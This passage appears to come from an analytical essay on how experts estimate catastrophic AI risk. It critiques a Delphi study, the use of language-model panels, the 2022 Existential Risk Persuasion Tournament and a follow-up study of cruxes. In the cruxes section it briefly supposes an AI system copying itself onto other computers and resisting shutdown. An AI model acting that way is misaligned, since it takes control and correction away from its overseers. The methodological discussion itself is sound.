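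The panelists also received summaries, written by a language model, of the experts' comments. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, the summary described skepticism about practical countermeasures as dominant. It covered only 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk, so a hurried reader could have mistaken the commenters' views for the panel's. One expert wrote a long rebuttal of a view reported in the summary. Because everyone who rated a risk received the same summary, any slant in it could have pushed them all in one direction. The experts could also open the original comments, and reading them would have helped protect against such a slant.

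Saeri and colleagues also prefilled the questionnaire with each expert's earlier answers. This made a very long questionnaire more bearable, but it also made it easier to leave an answer unchanged than to revise it, since revising a severity rating meant redistributing 100 points across five levels. Prefilling probably worked against herding, but it makes stable answers hard to interpret. An expert who kept the same estimate may have weighed the opposing arguments and found them weak, or may have clicked through without reconsidering.

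Most experts apparently had only one chance to revise their severity estimates in response to feedback. The supplement's example of feedback on vulnerability applies to rounds 2 and 3, while its example for severity applies only to round 3. One expert's comment on severity also refers to "my Round-2 judgment". The experts probably first rated severity in October, then saw the panel's answers and could revise their own in November.

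Saeri and colleagues report a single set of severity results, with no comparison between rounds, so it is unclear whether the answers changed or moved toward the middle. The data are public, so other researchers may be able to find out. The published comments show that some experts engaged with the feedback. One raised several severity scores after reading the argument that competition between developers lies behind many other disasters. Another argued that the panel's median for how vulnerable AI users are was wrong, because users would suffer from an attack but developers and the companies deploying the systems are the ones exposed to it. A third declined to change an estimate because people had already suffered the harm in question. The researchers picked these comments partly for their clarity, so the selection does not show how common each response was.

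### The 10% figures

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. These were among the highest figures:

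| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

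Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but the tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, as about 800 million deaths.

In the Delphi study, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. The top level of the scale also included the collapse of infrastructure across a continent and a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when people testing the questionnaire pointed out that some harms already cost more than that each year.

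Even $100 billion over five years is small relative to the world economy. One expert noted that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, which could happen in a future that is good for most people. Panelists who commented on fraud and cyberattacks treated the threshold as $20 billion a year and claimed that losses already exceeded it. A panelist who reads the question this way is estimating whether existing losses will continue, while another may be estimating the chance of a pandemic from an engineered virus. The published mean combines the two answers.

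The experts also did not estimate the chance that at least one of these catastrophes will occur. That chance cannot be calculated by treating the 18 risks as independent, because one event could count under several of the overlapping categories. With a 10% probability for each risk, that calculation would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading. They describe 10% as a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could push some risks above or below it.

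The team's forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarizes the main result as "experts judged a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes". The figures are means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, so they don't show that most of the experts gave at least 10%.

The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Saeri and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which usually means drawing repeated samples from the experts' answers. A 95% interval 9.5 points wide implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. Since the standard error is approximately the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, the standard deviation is about 27 points with 120 experts, or about 22 if only 80 of them rated this risk. Nobody can answer below zero, so a mean of 21.5% with a spread that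 large probably means that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones. The median was very likely below 21.5%, perhaps by a lot. The mean is therefore not comparable with the medians from the XPT, even apart from the difference in definitions.

The interval also does not account for any error that these experts share, such as overestimating how quickly AI is improving, so the true probability could lie far outside it.

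Saeri and colleagues did test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. According to their methods section, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to match it exactly. (The supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%.) Of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. Part of this difference follows from the scale, because a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose the highest rating, while a median of 3 leaves room for disagreement in both directions.

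They applied no such test to severity, reasonably, because a threshold designed for single ratings doesn't suit a probability distribution. The 10% figures are therefore averages, and the study provides no evidence that the experts agreed on them. The experts disagreed most about the tails. Many put most of their probability around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over how much to assign to catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rates. Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step.

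The team ranked the risks by mean severity, calculated by multiplying each level, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. When every expert could pick three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but twentieth in severity. Experts may worry about risks outside their own field for different reasons, or the severity scale may not capture everything that bothers them.

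The fall from 21.5% to 12% is a difference between two sets of expert estimates, not a measured effect of any policy. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigations brief because they feared that details would anchor the answers, so different experts may have imagined quite different measures. The same people rated both scenarios, and the wording made it obvious which estimate should be lower. One panelist noticed that the panel had lowered its estimates for one risk by about five points, and wondered how much of this came from a liking for round numbers. The direction of the change is less informative than the average expert's expectation that substantial danger would remain after measures that governments might realistically take.

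### Replacing panelists with language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz tried to make Delphi faster by giving every role to a language model. In their main experiments, five panelists each received a persona, a short description of an expert such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The panelists answered separately, a model acting as mediator summarized their answers, and the panelists then revised them. All the paper's replications of human studies cost about $180 in computing fees.

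Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. The mean estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while using the mean of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But when the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the estimates had little or no relation to the true scores. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

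Estimating a missing score from a list of similar scores is very different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the models did worse on questions further from known cases. Lorenz and Fritz also used the models to repeat a study in which scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

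Their ransomware experiment contains an unusually clear case of a summary leading a panelist away from the right answer, on the ambiguous question mentioned in the previous section. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 when victims pay, and a 30% chance that they do. The question was meant to be about the first figure, and the human experts had read it that way. Four of the five Opus panelists instead multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000.

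The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was notably higher. The fifth panelist lowered its estimate to $275,000, saying that it had been an outlier and "should moderate downward". No one had argued against its reading of the question or named the panelist. In the GPT-5.1 panel, four of five made the same mistake, but the one with the correct reading kept its estimate and wrote that the others were probably mixing the ransom with the chance of payment. A facilitator who looked only at the final Opus estimates would have seen near agreement on the wrong quantity.

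People may also move toward the group without mentioning it. In the human panel that first answered these questions, an index of the spread of estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, yet the experts cited the panel's mean or feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons. The two model panels did so in 46% and 50% of theirs. The human experts had also discussed the questions, so better arguments may account for some or all of their convergence. Even so, written reasons are an unreliable way to detect herding, because someone who has moved toward the group can easily justify the new estimate with a point about the subject, such as hospital security.

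Lorenz and Fritz gave the models different personas to imitate the variety of a human panel, but personas of one model are probably not independent in any useful sense. In the first round of the ransomware study, two personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists read the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

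We can put these differences into the first section's formula for the effective number of judges. Suppose each panelist's error has one part from the model and one from the persona. If models typically differ twice as much as personas do, the model's part has about four times the variance. The errors of two personas on one model would then have a correlation of about 0.8. Five such personas are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent judges, and after the feedback they are equivalent to barely more than one. This is a rough calculation from only two models, and it ignores errors that both models share, which would reduce the number further.

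They found similar evidence when they replaced the five security-expert personas with five identical "superforecaster" personas and repeated the malware study. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus, whereas the two groups of human experts in the original study had differed by 16.6. Describing one panelist as a malware analyst and another as a compliance officer affects how they write about a problem more than it affects their conclusions.

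Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models, because feedback compresses the final spread. So asking several language models once is a better way to get several opinions than asking one model under several names, though the answers would still be far from fully independent, as Kohli found with nine models.

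## The 2022 tournament that paid experts to persuade each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave its panelists four months to argue with one another and offered money to those who argued well, whereas a Delphi panelist can write a comment and hope the others read it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), run by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Tetlock is the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters.

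Karger describes the tournament's origins in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, when COVID-19 had made people think about disasters and the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his risk estimates in *The Precipice*. Many people cited Ord's estimates, but they came from one person, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of many experts' views on all the main risks together.

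Forecasting tournaments normally score people once the outcomes are known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The XPT therefore also rewarded things that organizers could judge at once, such as the quality of an explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, describes the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good forecasts.

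### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. FRI has published the exact split both as 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and as the reverse. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger recalls that only about ten were nuclear specialists, and the AI specialists numbered several dozen at most. The AI experts' medians therefore come from far fewer people than the 169 who took part.

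Experts applied to take part. The Effective Altruism Forum notice *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked anyone interested to fill in a form that included questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts then classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled the cases where they disagreed. FRI recruited superforecasters by writing to many of them personally and posting on a forum they share.

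Partly as a result, many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Going to a meetup is a weak sign of what somebody believes, but it is the kind of shared background that the first section described as a threat to independence. Some of the disagreement between the experts and superforecasters could come from their different social circles.

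Other selection effects are harder to assess. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and didn't expect to enjoy the work. If more stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would have made the expert group less worried than the field. Another reader of FRI's announcement suggests that the expert group was more worried than the field. In this reader's view, superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, but it is unusual for an expert to agree to spend months debating extinction with strangers, and those who do may be more open to unusual conclusions.

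### What participants could see at each stage

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as spending on AI. FRI spent about six months on the definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. The definition of a catastrophe caused by AI ran to three pages.

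In the first stage, participants forecast without seeing each other's answers, but they saw background material, which for AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. As with the 25% baseline in the malware pilot, people forecasting privately could still be influenced by a number the organizers had supplied. The AI experts' first median for extinction by 2100 was 6%, close enough to 5% to suggest that the list influenced them. However, the superforecasters saw the same list and their first median was 0.5%, so it can't have influenced them much.

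In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, where they could read their teammates' forecasts and reasons and then revise their own. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might have argued with a virologist and a nuclear historian. Forecasts could converge within each group at this stage while the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

In the third stage, FRI brought the two groups together by merging each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Members still communicated only through typed comments on an online platform. One participant remembers teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose replies often took more than a week. In the fourth stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and discussions, and its members could revise their own forecasts one last time.

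Because of this order, a mistake that persuaded one team could not spread to another until the fourth stage. Mistakes also could not spread between the separate groups in Buenos Aires. The forecasts from the end of the third stage are therefore more useful than the final ones to anyone who wants the most independent judgments that still reflect some debate. The sequence also shows whether people changed their forecasts after hearing from their own side or from the other. It does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of time, which would have required some participants to wait the same months without seeing anyone's arguments and then forecast again.

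Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, roughly a million of them about AI. FRI's analysts read and summarized them. People who were more worried about AI expected faster progress, doubted that researchers would align AI systems with human values, and thought that companies and governments would deploy powerful systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow, had more faith in alignment research, and thought that regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use. Some also argued that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them.

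### Money for accuracy and for persuasion

FRI offered three kinds of reward. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) explains that FRI promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. On some questions, it also rewarded participants who came close to predicting their peers' answers, which can be scored immediately. Finally, to reward persuasion, it paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

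None of these rewards depended on being right about 2100. A prize due in 78 years motivates hardly anybody, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For the most important questions, FRI had to rely on the other two rewards.

Votes measure reasonably well whether a comment helped its readers, but poorly whether it moved them closer to the truth. The recruitment notice said that participants would write explanations to persuade others to change their views in the right direction, but nobody knew which direction that was on extinction by 2100. Teammates may also give more votes to a comment that offers a better argument for what they already believe than to one that shows they are wrong. This would have been a particular problem in the second stage, when superforecasters had only other superforecasters as teammates.

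The prizes also rewarded participants for persuading others, but not directly for admitting their own mistakes. A participant could compete for the prize by writing well while only skimming other people's arguments. The XPT was therefore a better test of whether money produces good explanations than of whether it makes people listen. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, says their quality varied a lot.

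### The final forecasts

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The medians therefore reflect what both groups believed before chatbots became familiar to the public and before much more capable systems followed, and are not current estimates.

In the table, a catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. For AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, the expert column covers only specialists in that field.

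| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | about 2% | about 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |
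| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Other pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

The two 6% figures are easy to confuse. The experts' final median for extinction from all causes was 6%, and the AI experts' first, private median for extinction from AI alone was also 6%. At one point in the interview, Karger himself gives the all-cause figures, 6% and 1%, as the forecasts for AI.

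FRI reports that the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons was 7.4 times the superforecasters', nearly as large a multiple as for AI. The gap in percentage points is small because both groups thought nuclear extinction very unlikely. Karger thinks ratios matter to someone multiplying the probability by the harm a disaster would do, while percentage points matter to someone who wants to get the risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

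The AI experts and the superforecasters seem to have disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and less about how often one would end in extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for catastrophe (3% out of 12%), and the superforecasters' was about a fifth (0.38% out of 2%). These fractions are approximate, because a ratio of two medians is not the same as the median person's ratio. For all causes combined, the fractions were further apart, at 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected a larger share of catastrophes to come from wars and pandemics, which they thought would almost always leave survivors.

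The groups were also closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their median dates for AI having written three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. They differed much more about the economic effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Someone could accept nearly all of the experts' account of future AI abilities and still share the superforecasters' doubts about how quickly those abilities would change the world.

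The two groups differed less in their priorities than in their probabilities. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only on one version of a different question, which asked them to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

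For other decisions, the choice of group matters a great deal. Clancy used the XPT's biological forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm, since it could also enable terrorists to engineer viruses sooner. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' figures make faster science harmful on balance if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' figures to give the same result. Clancy considers the XPT forecasts the best available and leans toward the superforecasters, but nothing in the tournament shows which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups were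 about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates, 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, fell between those of the two groups. In the lightning experiment from the section on private estimates, the same people's medians dropped to 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular figure.

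Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried this change of format with experts or superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities than the public and many had settled views, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. It would have to be far smaller to be negligible, though, because the change altered the public's AI estimate about 600,000-fold, while the tournament set out to narrow an eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

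### How far people moved

Between the private first forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. How much convergence this represents depends on the scale:

| Measure of the gap | First forecasts | Final forecasts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52% |
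| Ratio of experts to superforecasters | 12 | 7.9 | 34% |
| Log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 10% to 18%, which makes it better suited to comparing small probabilities. The gap closed by more than half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds.

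The superforecasters also moved away from the experts. If the two groups had been learning equally from each other, the superforecasters' median should have risen. Both medians fell, and the gap narrowed because the experts' median fell further. A general decline in worry can produce this result without any persuasion. If everyone had halved their first estimate after reading reassuring news, the medians would have become 3% and 0.25%. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but the experts' median would still have been 12 times the superforecasters'. Karger raises this possibility himself, since AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

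Dropouts could have had a similar effect. According to figures that a reader of FRI's announcement took from the report, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If those rates apply to the 169 participants, about 40 experts and 70 superforecasters stayed. Suppose nine AI experts had begun with estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried people then left, the median would fall to 3% without anyone changing an answer. There is no particular reason to think that the most worried experts left, and the median would have risen if the least worried had. But unless the two medians come from the same people, the fall from 6% to 3% mixes changes of mind with changes in who was answering.

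The experts and superforecasters also converged somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from all causes. The experts' first forecasts of computing for AI in 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters', but after discussion the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. This looks more like mutual persuasion, though FRI couldn't compare first and final forecasts on most of the shorter-run questions because it had too few of the first.

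FRI concluded that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, which counts against the simplest version of the complaint that people didn't engage enough. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm their existing views.

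Karger remembers two kinds of exchange that show the difference between copying a number and learning from an argument. In one, an expert based a forecast on the estimates in Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. They went back and forth without resolving the disagreement. The superforecaster was refusing to copy someone else's estimate, which a procedure for independent judgment should encourage, but Ord's reasons might have deserved more attention than his numbers. In the other kind, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate agreed and revised the forecast. FRI was paying for exchanges of the second kind. On the long-run risks, these were too rare, or changed people's estimates too little, to move the medians much.

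### People who worried about AI worried about everything

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. FRI describes the correlations across topics as high. Part of a participant's forecast about AI therefore seems to reflect how they judge risks in general, rather than their view of AI alone.

A simple model shows why that would limit persuasion. Suppose each person's estimate, in log-odds, is the sum of a general level of pessimism and a part specific to the risk. If both parts vary equally across people, estimates for two risks will have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. If months of debate about AI then remove every disagreement specific to AI, half the variance remains. The typical distance between people shrinks by only about 29%, because distance is proportional to the square root of variance.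 To close the rest of the gap, participants would have to argue about whatever makes them generally optimistic or pessimistic, and they may never do that in a debate about AI.

The general part could come from a habit of answering rather than a belief about the world. Some people rarely write a number below 1%, which would raise all of their answers together. The risks themselves are also connected. A participant who thinks AI will help terrorists build viruses has good reason to give high figures for both AI and engineered viruses, and one who expects a war between great powers might raise the estimates for both nuclear weapons and AI.

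Karger points to asteroids and other natural causes of extinction as evidence that the experts were not just more pessimistic about everything. Both groups put that risk at about 0.004%, which shows that the experts were willing to give very small numbers. But this is the risk for which people can look up a base rate, so a general tendency to pessimism would affect it least. The forecast fits equally well whether the experts are more worried only where there is good reason or wherever there is little data to constrain their estimates.

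### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public reviews of research, evaluated FRI's report before the journal version came out. It published the first review, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, in July 2024. One of the evaluators' larger requests was for more statistical metrics and more statistical inference, meaning tests of how far the results could be due to chance.

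The result on convergence shows why they might have wanted this. Karger says that the narrowing of the gap on extinction from AI has a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in 20. But he adds that this calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and he doesn't put much weight on it. Teammates had spent months reading one another's arguments. Suppose the changes made by a team's 12 members have a correlation of 0.2. By the first section's formula, the variance of their average change is then 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2, times what it would be if they were independent. After this correction, a change in a group's average that had only just reached a p-value of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.27, which few researchers would report as a finding. The correction for AI experts alone could be smaller, since each team had only a few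 of them.

FRI's confidence intervals are also easy to misread. A reader of the announcement noticed that the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk had an upper end only about twice its lower end, which seems very precise for such a question. Another reader explained that the interval describes uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say, not how uncertain each superforecaster is. Rounding probably narrows the interval further. If a large share of the group answers exactly 1%, the median will be 1% in almost any sample of similar people, even if none of them knows much about extinction.

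After the journal article appeared, The Unjournal used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare it with the earlier report. According to Claude's comparison, some of the changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but several of the major suggestions, including the one about metrics and inference, were not adopted in the article. In its comment under FRI's announcement, The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators could be mistaken, or that the suggested changes might not have been warranted, and invited the researchers to respond.

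## Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what would change their minds and then run a joint study. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this as an alternative to the usual academic dispute, in which the two sides publish replies to each other and neither concedes anything. In one well-known case, Kahneman and a colleague reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only for an unhappy minority.

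The data for that dispute already existed, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to reanalyze. They have to look for events that could happen before a catastrophe and would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's belief about the larger question. For instance, a skeptic might say they would worry far more about extinction if an AI system copied itself onto other computers and resisted shutdown.

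### Had the skeptics heard the arguments?

After FRI published the XPT's results in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He thought that even a smart person probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also answering dozens of other questions. If he was right, the two sides' failure to converge is weak evidence of what a proper debate would achieve.

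FRI had by then run a smaller study that tested this objection, in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI expected them to give a probability above 10%. The question this time was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

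FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. FRI found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. Eleven people from one network probably share many assumptions, for the reasons given in the first section. The skeptics had already spent four months in the XPT and still did not think the risk was high.

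The participants worked for eight weeks. The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks. On these calls, each person tried to summarize the other's view, and then the pair looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative.

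The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, all of it on AI. The 2023 study therefore tests Alexander's objection fairly well, since the skeptics had certainly encountered the arguments by the end. It is a weaker test of the opposite complaint, that the concerned participants had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics, because the concerned group put in far fewer hours and FRI gave them no equivalent reading list.

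At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants attributed all three points to them. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned participants see alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a hard technical problem and expect competition to make developers careless.

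FRI's list of the arguments that the concerned group attributed to the skeptics leaves out two of the skeptics' main ones: that 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous, and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. A few concerned participants touched on both points in their comments. Still, the two arguments are close to the issues of timing and goals that FRI later identified as central to the disagreement.

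Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how similar the lists were. A stricter test would have mixed the summaries with the originals and asked the skeptics to identify which ones a skeptic had written. FRI also did not ask participants directly whether the other group understood them, and some volunteered that the other group did not. The report describes the evidence against the low-engagement objection as "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because participants worked for eight weeks and could restate the other side's case fairly well, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, but someone can summarize an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing.

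### Who moved, and why

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so they would probably have lowered their forecasts without the study.

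Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's first and last forecast, so readers can see where the five-point fall came from. The participant with the middle forecast went from 25% to 20% and was one of the three who attributed their change to the outside reaction. If that person had kept the same forecast, the group's median would have stayed at 25% despite all the other changes. The apparent convergence between the groups therefore depends on one person's response to the news.

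Some changes did come from the discussions. The most worried participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people survive, and cited the forum as one reason. One skeptic initially raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptic was also responding to learning that someone else's estimate was higher than expected. They later concluded that regulation would slow AI down and finished below their original estimate.

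Another skeptic doubled their forecast "in light of most people being above me", a clear case of herding. FRI's participants debated for several weeks with their forecasts in view, so the procedure did nothing to prevent herding. But the herding had little effect on the results, because this skeptic had earlier cut their forecast without explanation and still ended at 0.02%, down from an initial 0.1%.

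### The value of information

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. All but one, a question about economic growth by 2070, had deadlines around 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

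Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the remaining number, the risk if C does not happen, from a rule that any consistent forecaster must obey:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Today's forecast is the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In one example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, their estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

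One skeptic discovered this rule during the study. The skeptic had told others there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten.

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question. FRI based it on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q:

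KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

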